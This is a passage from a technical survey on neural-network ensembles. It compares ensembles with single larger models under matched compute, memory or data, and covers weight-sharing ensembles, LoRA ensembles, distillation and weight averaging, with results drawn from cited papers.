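"Equal computation" can also mean more than one thing when the amount of training data can change. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares ensembles with single models of the same total size when the data is fixed. When the data grows with the model, it instead matches training computation, counted as parameters times data and summed over the members. These two methods can lead to single models of very different sizes. If every model trains on 100 bytes of text per parameter, training computation grows with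 the square of model size. A single model that takes as much computation to train as five members then has only √5, or about 2.2, times the parameters of one member, compared with five times when total size is matched. It also uses less than half the ensemble's computation per query.

In several experiments with fixed data, ensembles did better than a single larger network. In *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks of four widths on CIFAR-10. Eight networks of width 2 reached the same 95% accuracy as one network of width 8, with 80 million operations per image instead of 150 million. On ImageNet they used EfficientNets, a family of networks numbered from B0 upwards that increase together in width, depth and image resolution. Two B3 networks were more accurate than one B4 and used less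 computation, but ensembles of B0, the smallest network, were much less accurate than a single B1 for the same computation.

*Wisdom of Committees* (Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues, 2020) extended this comparison to the largest EfficientNets and included total training time. Two B5 networks matched the accuracy of one B7 with 45% less computation per image and 40% less training time.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Operations per image | Training time (TPU days) |
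|---|---|---|---|
| One B6 | 83.7% | 19.1 billion | 128 |
| One B3 and two B4 | 83.6% | 10.6 billion | 88 |
| One B7 | 84.1% | 37 billion | 160 |
| Two B5 | 84.1% | 20.5 billion | 96 |
| Three B5 | 84.3% | 30.8 billion | 144 |

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a small network's errors come mostly from bias, meaning that neither the network nor an average of several like it can represent the right answer, whereas a large network's errors come mostly from variance between training runs, which averaging reduces. Going from a single EfficientNet-B5 to a B7 also adds only 0.8 percentage points of accuracy for 3.6 times the computation, which makes the B7 easy for an ensemble of two B5s to beat.

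Ensembles can also save computation by running as a cascade, which an ordinary single network cannot do. The first network answers alone if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, the next one runs and the system averages their predictions. Wang and colleagues built a cascade that matched B7's accuracy with an average of 6.9 billion operations per image, 5.4 times fewer than B7, and cut average latency from 127 to 23 milliseconds. They measured this on ordinary ImageNet images. Under distribution shift, less confident predictions would send more images to the later networks and reduce the saving, while a confidently wrong first network would stop the cascade too early.

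Two further papers hold memory fixed instead of computation. In *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020) replaced one wide network with sixteen thinner ones that had the same total number of weights, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 80.6% to 82.52%. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found that splitting the network also improved negative log-likelihood after temperature scaling, at every memory budget tested. It reports that a fairly small number of thinner networks is only moderately slower to train and use than the wide one.

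*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) reaches a different conclusion for networks whose hidden features are random and fixed, so that training only sets the last layer. Averaging M such networks divides the variance of their predictions by about M, and making one network M times as wide has nearly the same effect. The paper proves a bound on the difference between the two, and its argument holds for any test distribution, including a shifted one. In its experiments with ordinary deep networks, ensembles and single networks with the same total number of weights also performed about equally well.

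The theory assumes fixed features, and more of them than are needed to fit the training examples. Real networks learn their features and may stop improving as they grow, so the theory doesn't rule out the results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Across these studies, enlarging a single network is the better use of computation until further increases in size add little, after which an ensemble is better.

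The papers that favour ensembles measured ID performance, but the work of Abe and colleagues makes their results relevant to shifted data. If ensembles and single networks follow the same trend between ID and OOD accuracy, the option that needs less computation to reach a given ID accuracy should also need less to reach the corresponding OOD accuracy. This inference would fail for shifts where the trend doesn't hold, such as Camelyon17, where ID accuracy hardly predicts accuracy at the new hospital.

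### Regularisation and ensembles when text is scarce

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) compared larger networks, stronger regularisation and ensembles in language models. Spending on pretraining computation grows much faster than the supply of web text, so they studied how to get the best model from a fixed amount of text when computation is unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), passing over the text many times.

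With the usual settings, the models overfitted. The one with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than the one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues then tuned the step size, the number of passes and the weight decay together for each size, and found that the largest models needed a weight decay over 30 times the standard value of 0.1. With these settings, loss fell steadily as models grew, and followed

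loss ≈ 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The constant 3.43 is the loss that an infinitely large model should reach. The best the usual recipe managed was 3.75.

They trained several models of 300 million parameters with different random seeds and averaged their raw scores. The loss of this ensemble approaches 3.34 as the number of members grows, and only three members were needed to do better than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of any size. With enough members, it was best to train each one with more passes and less weight decay than would be best for a model on its own, which lowered the limit to 3.27. Overfitting apparently does less harm in an ensemble because averaging cancels much of the resulting error. Increasing both the size and the number of members lowers the limit to 3.17. Size still matters, since ensembles of the smallest models,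 with 150 million parameters, never match the loss of the large regularised model.

Of the total improvement from 3.75 to 3.17, a little over half comes from a single large model with proper regularisation, and the rest requires ensembling. The regularised model uses no more computation per query than an ordinary one of its size, but finding its settings requires searching over three hyperparameters at every model size. The limits are also extrapolated from only four model sizes and ensembles of up to five members. Tuning affects how reliable the comparison is, too. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises other recent recommendations for data-limited training as suboptimal because they hold the hyperparameters fixed as models grow.

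One small model can retain much of the ensemble's advantage. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a new model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of this text and the original training text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best regularised model of the same size and 3.32 for the ensemble. Training this way takes far more computation, but each query needs only one small model.

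All these losses are for held-out text from the same source as the training text, so they measure ID performance. Kim and colleagues also tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday physics and school science, where the best ensemble was about 9% better on average than the best unregularised model. These questions differ in form from web text, but the sets were not designed to measure a particular shift. The study is good evidence that the benefits of regularisation and ensembling add to each other when data is limited. It supports a claim about OOD performance only if models with lower ID loss also do better on shifted text, which Kim and colleagues did not test. They also reported no results on calibration or detection.

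### What makes image-text models robust

The other way to spend the computation is on data. The best-known example is CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million images from the web, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training proceeds in batches of n image-text pairs:

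1. Compute the vectors of all n images and all n texts, and scale each to length one.
2. For every image i and text j, compute a similarity sᵢⱼ, the dot product of their vectors divided by a learned constant.
3. Reduce the loss −(1/2n) Σᵢ [log(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)) + log(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ))].

The first term in the brackets rewards the model for picking the right text for each image out of the n texts, and the second rewards it for picking the right image for each text. This is called contrastive training because it moves matching pairs together and all other pairs apart.

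The trained model can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and computes its vector once. The model then assigns each image to the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector.

Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet that had exactly the same ImageNet accuracy:

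| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference because ImageNet-A's images were selected using a ResNet-50, which is closely related to the ResNet-101. In the other rows, effective robustness is still far higher than for any ensemble in the study by Abe and colleagues.

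CLIP differs from the ResNet in its data, training objective, use of language and size, so this comparison cannot show which of these differences matters. Taori and colleagues had earlier found some evidence that the data matters. The 204 ImageNet models they tested generally lacked effective robustness, and the main exception was models trained on larger and more varied datasets. Such training helped in several cases but left most of the accuracy gap in place.

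Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) then examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*: the number of training images, the distribution the images come from, language during training, language at test time, and the contrastive loss. In one experiment, they recovered the original captions of many ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP-style model on the captioned images. Although it was trained with language and the contrastive loss, this model was no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet. They concluded that the more varied training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

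If the cause is the data, part of the gain may come from training images that resemble the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by training CLIP models on their style-filtered subsets of LAION. When they trained on natural photographs alone and tested on renditions such as drawings, they found that images in the same style as the test set explained a significant part of CLIP's usual performance. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* also found that the advantage of CLIP-like models shrinks when the comparison controls for accuracy on data like their own training data as well as on ImageNet. CLIP remains just as useful for classifying sketches, but both results weaken the case that it would do as well on inputs that are rare on the web.

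A more recent study puts more weight on size. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models, including several versions of CLIP, with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and 1.2 million to 22 billion training images. They altered images in six ways, among them the corruptions of ImageNet-C, the renditions of ImageNet-R and overlaid geometric patterns, and measured how often a model failed on images it had classified correctly before. Taken alone, ten times as much data went with a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower. But the larger models also tended to have more data, and with both factors in one formula the result was

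failure rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters).

Increasing model size tenfold thus lowers the failure rate by 12.5 percentage points, while ten times as much data lowers it by only half a point. Even across the full range of datasets in the study, the data term changes the predicted failure rate by about two points.

This does not contradict Fang and colleagues, since the formula uses the number of images, not their content. The most robust model was DINOv2-G, which learned from 142 million selected images without labels and failed on 10.3%. A version of SigLIP, an image-text model of about the same size, came close to that result with 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute the difference to curation. They also think most CLIP models did worse than the amount of their data would predict because web data is of poor quality. However, the 36 models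 come from different developers and differ in many respects, so the separate effects of size and data are much less certain than in an experiment that changes one factor at a time.

### Size and data in text retrieval

Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) did vary model size and data separately, in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*. Dense retrieval uses a network to turn a search query and each document into vectors, and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The study fine-tuned language models of 0.5 to 87 million parameters on 30,000 to 480,000 pairs of a query and a matching passage. For the English models, the ID test used the same web-search dataset as the training, and the OOD test used BEIR, a collection of 18 retrieval datasets for nine kinds of task. A second set of experiments in Chinese had a similar design.

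OOD loss fell smoothly with both size and data, along curves of the form

loss = (M / parameters)^μ + δ,

where M, μ and δ are constants fitted to the results, and a similar formula holds for the number of training pairs. Liu and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on data, and ranking quality on ID queries more on model size. The exponents from their joint fit, in which robustness also includes resistance to deliberate attacks, support the conclusion about size more clearly. The size exponent is 0.10 for robustness and 0.38 for ID ranking. A model ten times as large therefore removes about 21% of the size-dependent part of the loss in the first case and 58% in the second. The data exponents are 0.78 and 1.10, so in proportional terms data does not help robustness more than it helps ID ranking. Extra size simply helps robustness much less.

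Every model trained for the same 10,000 steps, so using more pairs added labelling costs but no training computation. Liu and colleagues put the cost of a labelled pair at about 60 cents, or about $288,000 for the full set of 480,000. Using queries written by a large language model was cheaper and gave OOD performance close to that with human-written data. From their curves, they also estimate that improving a current 7-billion-parameter retrieval model by 10% on both measures would take 175 billion parameters and ten times the data. That estimate is very rough, since their own models had at most 87 million parameters.

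Here the extra data came from the same distribution as before and still improved performance on other tasks. In the CLIP experiments, variety was the factor that mattered. The two findings are compatible because the largest retrieval set was still small by web pretraining standards, and more pairs from a general search engine also cover more topics.

### Paying for pretraining and reusing it

A model needs to be pretrained only once, usually by its developer. Radford and colleagues trained their largest vision transformer, the type of network in the comparison with the ResNet-101, for 12 days on 256 graphics processors, or about 3,070 processor-days. Someone who downloads the finished model can use it for zero-shot classification without further training, and so can need less computation than someone who trains even one network, let alone an ensemble of five.

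The best CLIP model has about 428 million parameters, roughly as many as ten ResNet-101s. Classifying many images with this one pretrained model could therefore take more compute than classifying them with an ensemble of five smaller networks. Zimmerli and colleagues point out that a larger model increases the compute needed for every query, while more training data does not.

A large pretrained model is also not always the best one to reuse. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, tested several pretrained networks on 816,183 chest X-rays from seven datasets. They kept Meta's 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 frozen, trained only a small classifier on its output, and compared it with fully fine-tuned networks of 86 to 89 million parameters. They report performance as AUROC, which here measures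 how well a network ranks X-rays with a given finding above those without it, not how well it detects OOD inputs.

The frozen large model scored about 3 to 7 points lower than the best fine-tuned network on all seven datasets. On one large American dataset of 512 × 512 pixel images, it scored 78.9, compared with 82.7 for the best fine-tuned network. The frozen model learned from natural images, and a classifier on top cannot recover details missing from the model's output.

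The smaller network also needs less computation. The frozen model has about 80 times as many parameters, so a forward pass takes roughly 80 times as much computation. Even if each fine-tuning step takes three times the computation of a forward pass, training the small network for about 27 passes over the training set takes only as much computation as running the large one once on each training image. After training, the small network needs about 1/80 as much computation as the large one for each new X-ray.

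The comparison with the frozen model used test images from the same datasets as the training images, so it measures only ID performance. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested for shift only with the mid-sized networks, which they trained on X-rays from one American hospital dataset and tested on two others. AUROC fell by 0.9 to 2.7 points at 512 × 512 pixels, and the order of the pretraining methods stayed largely the same. Networks that started from DINOv3 scored 0.9 to 1.3 points higher on the new datasets than networks that started from ordinary ImageNet training. Increasing the image size from 224 to 512 pixels added a similar 0.8 to 1.5 points, but made each pass over the training data take 3 to 3.5 times as long.

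Most of the extra computation for the user therefore came from the sharper images, as the better starting point added almost none. DINOv3's advantage did not extend to a dataset of children's X-rays with far fewer images and only three labels, where the choice of pretraining made no measurable difference. Fine-tuning can also remove some of the robustness gained in pretraining, even if the network does well on the new task's own test set.

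## Ensembles that share most of their weights

A deep ensemble of large pretrained networks is often impractical because every member needs its own full copy of the weights. Several methods avoid this by building the members from one network or one training run. Sharing weights reduces storage, but an ensemble of M members still needs about M forward passes per query if each member processes the input separately.

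Sharing also tends to make the members' errors more alike, which limits the benefit of averaging. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) uses a standard formula for this limit. If the members' errors have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M].

With ρ = 0.5, even infinitely many members remove only half of the variance. With ρ = 0.9, they remove a tenth.

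### What the members share

Dropout is a form of regularisation that sets each unit's output to zero with probability p at each training step, so the network learns not to depend on any single unit. It divides the remaining outputs by 1 − p to keep the expected output the same. Monte Carlo dropout also zeroes units at random during inference and treats each forward pass as an ensemble member. The members share all their weights and differ only in which units are off.

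A snapshot ensemble consists of copies of one network saved during a single training run. The learning rate rises and falls in cycles, and a copy is saved at each low point. Training takes no longer than it does for one network, but storage and inference compute grow with the number of copies. Early copies differ more from the rest but are less accurate.

BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, stores one weight matrix W per layer and two short vectors, rᵢ and sᵢ, for each member i. The member's weights are

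Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ),

where ∘ multiplies matrices or vectors entry by entry. The matrix rᵢsᵢᵀ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one another. The software never has to construct Wᵢ, because Wᵢx = rᵢ ∘ (W(sᵢ ∘ x)). Each member simply rescales the layer's inputs and outputs in its own way.

In a standard mid-sized vision transformer, one layer maps 768 inputs to 3,072 outputs and so has 2,359,296 weights. A BatchEnsemble member adds 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, so eight members add 30,720, or 1.3%. Eight separate layers would have 18.9 million weights. The saving is smaller in small layers. For example, eight members add 512 numbers to a layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs, which is 50% of its 1,024 weights.

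Sharing weights does not reduce the arithmetic in the same way. BatchEnsemble runs all M members at once by repeating each input M times and multiplying every copy by the shared matrix. This is much faster than M separate passes only if those passes would leave part of the processor idle.

MIMO (multi-input multi-output) reduces the arithmetic needed to run an ensemble by training one network that takes M inputs at once and has M output layers. During training, the inputs are different random examples, and each output layer learns to label one of them. At inference, all M inputs are the same image, and the method averages the M predictions from a single pass. This relies on spare capacity in the network. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, note that earlier researchers could remove 70–80% of a network's connections without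 affecting its predictions. Even so, MIMO usually works best with only three or four members. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) found that Packed-Ensembles, which divide one network's width among independent members, similarly get worse as the number of members grows.

### Measured costs on industrial images

Thuy and Benoit compared these methods on synthetic pictures of five kinds of industrial part. Their base network was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 80,865 weights. Costs in the table are relative to one such network.

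| Method | Members | Training time | Inference time | Weights stored | ID accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 1× | 1× | 1× | 97.7% | 0.105 |
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 8× | 8× | 8× | 98.5% | 0.044 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 8 | 1× | 8× | 8× | 97.2% | 0.105 |
| BatchEnsemble | 8 | 1.85× | about 1.5× | about 1.1× | 98.7% | 0.050 |
| MIMO | 3 | 1.5× | about 1.15× | about 1× | 96.6% | 0.106 |

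BatchEnsemble and MIMO learned more slowly, so their training times include 50% more passes over the data. BatchEnsemble took only about 1.2 times as long per pass as one network, although it did roughly eight times the arithmetic. A network this small probably leaves most of a graphics processor idle, so the time ratio may be higher for larger networks.

To test OOD detection, Thuy and Benoit mixed 1,500 pictures of the familiar parts with 3,000 pictures of ten unfamiliar kinds of part. They counted every answer on an unfamiliar part as wrong, so accepting every prediction would give an accuracy of about one third. When they accepted only the most certain predictions, accuracy reached about 45% for the single network and 65% for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble did better than the deep ensemble at every threshold. MIMO roughly matched the deep ensemble on this test, even though it was less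 accurate than a single network on familiar parts.

### BatchEnsemble under stronger shifts

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable result with a larger network. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs, used four ensemble members or four dropout passes, and ran each method with five random seeds. The table shows results on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, and AUROC for distinguishing SVHN's house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

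| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | NLL | ECE | AUROC, SVHN | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 55.8% | 2.55 | 0.323 | 0.893 | 15 min |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 57.8% | 2.05 | 0.251 | 0.884 | 18 min |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 2.36 | 0.308 | 0.888 | 61 min |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 1.68 | 0.206 | 0.924 | 75 min |

BatchEnsemble did about as well as a single network on all three goals but took four times as long to train. Monte Carlo dropout matched the deep ensemble's accuracy under shift, but the deep ensemble had clearly better probabilities and was the only method to improve detection. Dropout needed less training and storage than the deep ensemble, but it didn't reduce inference compute because it needed four passes per image. Zamyatin and colleagues report switching dropout on only at test time, so these figures would exclude any benefit from dropout as a regulariser.

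The BatchEnsemble members made nearly the same predictions. On the corrupted images, their Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for the deep ensemble. In a smaller experiment on MNIST digits, the BatchEnsemble members' weights pointed in almost the same direction and their predicted labels were nearly identical.

Zamyatin and colleagues connect this to a restriction on the weights. Dividing one BatchEnsemble member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, always gives a matrix of rank one, which is almost never true of two separately trained matrices. The restriction does not imply that the members' predictions are similar, however, since a small change to the weights can change a network's predictions a lot.

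Wen and colleagues had reported much better results than Zamyatin and colleagues, but they used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes over the data. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to these differences. They suspect that much of the gain Wen and colleagues reported came from the larger networks rather than from ensembling.

Longer training alone does not seem to close the gap between ensembles that share weights and deep ensembles. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, trained five-member ensembles of a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 320 epochs. At the highest corruption level, accuracy was 54.3% for a deep ensemble, 52.3% for a TreeNet, whose members share their lower layers, and 51.2% for BatchEnsemble. Expected calibration error was 0.170, 0.234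 and 0.285, respectively.

They then added a regulariser that pushes the members to disagree on images of random noise. For each noise image, it collects the members' raw scores as the columns of a matrix Y, scales each column to length one, and rewards a large log det(YᵀY), which is highest when the columns are at right angles. BatchEnsemble's accuracy under corruption rose to 54.5% and its ECE fell to 0.175, about the same as for the ordinary deep ensemble. The regulariser also improved the deep ensemble, to 57.9% and 0.134, so it kept its advantage over BatchEnsemble.

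BatchEnsemble has done better on tabular data and time series. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) used ten members and created a shift by excluding the most extreme values of two input variables from the training data. On California house prices, the typical prediction error rose from about 0.10 to 0.18 for both BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble, and to 0.54 for a single network and for Monte Carlo dropout. BatchEnsemble also matched the deep ensemble on most other measures. The single network was the best calibrated on the housing data, even under shift.

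Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image, make it harder for BatchEnsemble members to differ from one another. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the MNIST result, which came from a network without convolutions. Their networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units, so their results don't settle how BatchEnsemble behaves in larger networks.

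### Ensembles of low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune a pretrained network without changing its original weights. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it. In a LoRA ensemble, member i uses

Wᵢ = W₀ + BᵢAᵢ,

where Bᵢ has only r columns and Aᵢ only r rows. A matrix with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights. With r = 8, each member adds 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288, so sixteen members together add a third of one full copy. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) applied this to language models by averaging the predictions of separately trained adapters.

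*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) tested sixteen-member ensembles of vision transformers on CIFAR-100 and photographs of skin lesions. The fully fine-tuned members all started from the same pretrained network.

| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ECE | Skin-lesion accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, fully fine-tuned | 76.6% | 0.145 | 84.1% | 0.139 |
| One network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 83.2% | 0.085 |
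| Sixteen, fully fine-tuned | 79.8% | 0.100 | 85.8% | 0.105 |
| Sixteen with LoRA | 82.5% | 0.035 | 88.0% | 0.037 |

In ID tests on CIFAR-100, one LoRA network was about as accurate as an ensemble of sixteen fully fine-tuned networks and much better calibrated. LoRA limits what fine-tuning can change, which is a form of regularisation, and here that improved accuracy about as much as ensembling did. Adding more LoRA members raised accuracy further but made the model underconfident, which Mühlematter and colleagues corrected with temperature scaling. In ID tests on skin lesions, ensembling improved both accuracy and calibration, while LoRA alone slightly lowered accuracy.

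The LoRA ensemble had about 14 times fewer weights than the fully fine-tuned one and used 9 times less memory at inference. It was also over 5 times faster when classifying one image at a time. Training took about as long for both, because every member still had to process the training images.

For language models, temperature scaling can improve calibration more than adding a second ensemble member, and it is much simpler. Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On a set of difficult science questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 13.1% for one model, 10.1% for an ensemble of two and 4.4% for one model with temperature scaling. The comparison somewhat favours temperature scaling, because no temperature was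 fitted to the ensemble.

Akturk and colleagues also combined the large model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They added α times the large model's raw scores to β times the small model's, fitting both constants on validation data. This takes roughly a fifth more computation per query than the large model alone and lowered ECE to 3.9%. Most of the improvement in NLL came from rescaling the large model's scores, but adding the small model improved NLL a little further on every set. They tested only on ID questions.

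*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) provides some evidence from shifted data, using models that answer questions about chest X-rays. On PadChest, an OOD dataset, a LoRA ensemble was no better calibrated than a single adapter, while temperature scaling reduced the single adapter's ECE from 10–13% to 3.6%. On ID data, the ensemble did better than temperature scaling. The temperature result covers only 732 of the 861 PadChest examples, presumably because the others were used to fit the temperature. If so, this low-compute correction requires labelled examples from the new source.

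The adapters' accuracy on PadChest ranged from 52% to 92% depending on the random seed, and averaging their probabilities was less accurate than using the best adapter alone. By contrast, *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, a paper on predicting brain activity, found that changing the seed, the rank r, the adapted layers or the training subset produced little diversity, and less than changing the architecture did. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* found that the more of their training models share before branching, the less they disagree, and that the decline follows a power law. It infers that LoRA ensembles, whose members share all their pretraining, are much less diverse than separately trained models.

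Diversity also depends on how the small matrices are combined with the shared weights. *LoMETab* (2026) compared two ways of doing this in networks trained from scratch on tabular data. Multiplying each shared weight by one plus the matching entry of a low-rank matrix kept members much more diverse than adding the matrix to the weights.

Saving several adapters during a single training run also reduces training time. *ST-LoRA* (Farag, Hoxha et al., 2026) does this by combining LoRA with snapshot ensembling, for networks that outline crops in photographs. Its ensembles were competitive with full-weight snapshots in calibration under shift and in OOD detection, and needed far less storage. However, full-weight snapshots are a weaker baseline than separately trained networks, because snapshots from one run tend to make similar predictions.

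### Building an ensemble after training

Perturb-and-Correct makes an ensemble from a single finished network, without any further gradient training. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, describes the procedure, which repeats these steps for each member:

1. Add random noise to the weights of one hidden layer.
2. Run a set of training inputs through the original and the altered network, and record the altered layer's outputs h̃(x) and the original inputs z(x) to the next activation function.
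3. Refit the following layer's weights W and biases b by minimising Σₓ‖Wh̃(x) + b − z(x)‖², plus a penalty for moving far from their original values.

The correction cancels most of the noise on inputs like those used to fit it. On an unfamiliar input, the noise may change the hidden layer in a way that the correction does not cancel, and the members then disagree. Quint derives an exact formula for the noise that remains after the correction. The formula shows that an OOD input produces little disagreement if the noise affects it much as it affects familiar inputs.

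On CIFAR-10, Perturb-and-Correct detected images from similar datasets with an AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.911 for a deep ensemble of five networks. On less similar datasets, Perturb-and-Correct scored 0.951 and the deep ensemble 0.946. The deep ensemble was more accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, at 96.6% compared with 95.6%. Training the original network took 8,010 seconds and creating the perturbed members took at most about 100 more, whereas training 50 separate networks would take about 400,500 seconds. Perturb-and-Correct was no faster at inference, where both ensembles needed about 7 milliseconds per image with 50 members each.

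A single-network detector did better than Perturb-and-Correct with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The detector measures the Mahalanobis distance between an image's internal representation and those of the training images, which accounts for the spread of the training representations in each direction. It scored 0.788 on similar datasets and 0.926 on less similar ones, compared with 0.765 and 0.879 for Perturb-and-Correct. Perturb-and-Correct reduced the network's ID calibration error from 0.091 to 0.054, but it also fits a temperature, which may explain part of the reduction. Quint's image experiments measured detection rather than accuracy under shift.

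### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation is the main way to keep some of an ensemble's benefit with only one forward pass per query. A single network, called the student, learns to match the ensemble's averaged probabilities p̄ by minimising −Σ_c p̄_c log q_c, where q_c is the student's probability for class c. This loss is usually combined with the ordinary loss on the true labels. With five members and a student the size of one member, distillation takes at least six training runs, but storage and inference compute fall to those of a single member.

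A student that exactly reproduces an ensemble's average prediction has the same accuracy, calibration and total uncertainty as the ensemble, but it loses the disagreement between members. For example, both members of one ensemble might give two classes probabilities of 0.5 each, while in another ensemble one member is certain of the first class and the other is certain of the second. The two ensembles have the same average, so their students would give the same prediction, although only the second ensemble's members disagree. A detector that relies on disagreement therefore cannot use an ordinary student.

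One remedy is to give the student several output layers on a shared body and train each one to match a different ensemble member. Ferianc and Rodrigues (2022), in *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation*, found that this matching was not enough to make the output layers diverse in a single training run, so they added a penalty on the similarity between each layer's weights and the average of all the output layers' weights. The matching loss does not force the student to copy the ensemble on inputs unlike those used for distillation, where the members' disagreement would be most useful.

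## Averaging the weights of several networks

Weight averaging combines several trained networks into one by taking the mean of their weights. Unlike distillation, which also turns an ensemble into one network, it requires no further training. The averaged network takes up the storage of one network and needs one forward pass per query, however many networks went into the average.

### Why a weight average can act like an ensemble

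Let θ₁, …, θ_M be the weights of M networks of the same design, θ̄ their average, and f(x, θ) the output for input x. If each network lies close to θ̄, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x, θₘ) ≈ f(x, θ̄) + ∇f(x, θ̄) · (θₘ − θ̄).

Now average both sides over the M networks. The differences θₘ − θ̄ add up to zero, so the gradient term disappears and leaves

(1/M) Σₘ f(x, θₘ) ≈ f(x, θ̄).

The left side is the ensemble's prediction, and the right side is the averaged network's. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that the error of this approximation is on the order of the squared distance between the average and the network farthest from it. Halving the distances therefore cuts the error to about a quarter.

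The approximation can fail completely when the networks' weights are far apart. For example, the network f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁x) + a₂ max(0, w₂x) has two hidden units. With w = (1, −1) and a = (1, −1), it outputs x. Swapping the two units gives w = (−1, 1) and a = (−1, 1), and this network also outputs x. But averaging the weights of the two networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

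Networks trained from different random starts have the same problem on a larger scale, because they can learn the same feature in different hidden units. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) mixed the weights of five such ResNet-20s in random proportions. The resulting accuracy was 72 percentage points below the five networks' average on CIFAR-10 and 68 points below it on CIFAR-100. Reordering the hidden units to line the networks up reduced these losses to 15 and 41 points at best, still far too large for the mixed network to be useful.

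Weight averaging therefore needs linear connectivity, which means that for every λ between 0 and 1,

accuracy of (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B ≥ (1 − λ) · accuracy of θ_A + λ · accuracy of θ_B.

Researchers who average weights usually count two networks as sharing a loss basin only if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually meet this condition. So do networks that share the start of a training run, sometimes only the first few epochs, and then train separately.

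For squared error, Ramé and colleagues split the expected error of an averaged network into

bias² + variance/M + covariance · (M − 1)/M + a remainder that grows with the distance between the networks.

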